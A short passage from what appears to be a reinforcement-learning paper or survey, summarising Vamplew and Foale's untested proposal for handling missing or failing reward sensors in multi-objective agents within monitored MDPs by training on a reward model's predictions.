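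In a Mon-MDP the agent maximises a sum of rewards, so it needs to know only the average reward. Agents that must balance several goals need the actual rewards even after they have stopped learning, and Vamplew and Foale note that the sensors supplying those rewards may be absent or may fail. If a designer expects this, they recommend training the agent on the reward model's predictions from the start, so that it learns to take the certain reward of (3,3). They ran no experiments on this proposal.
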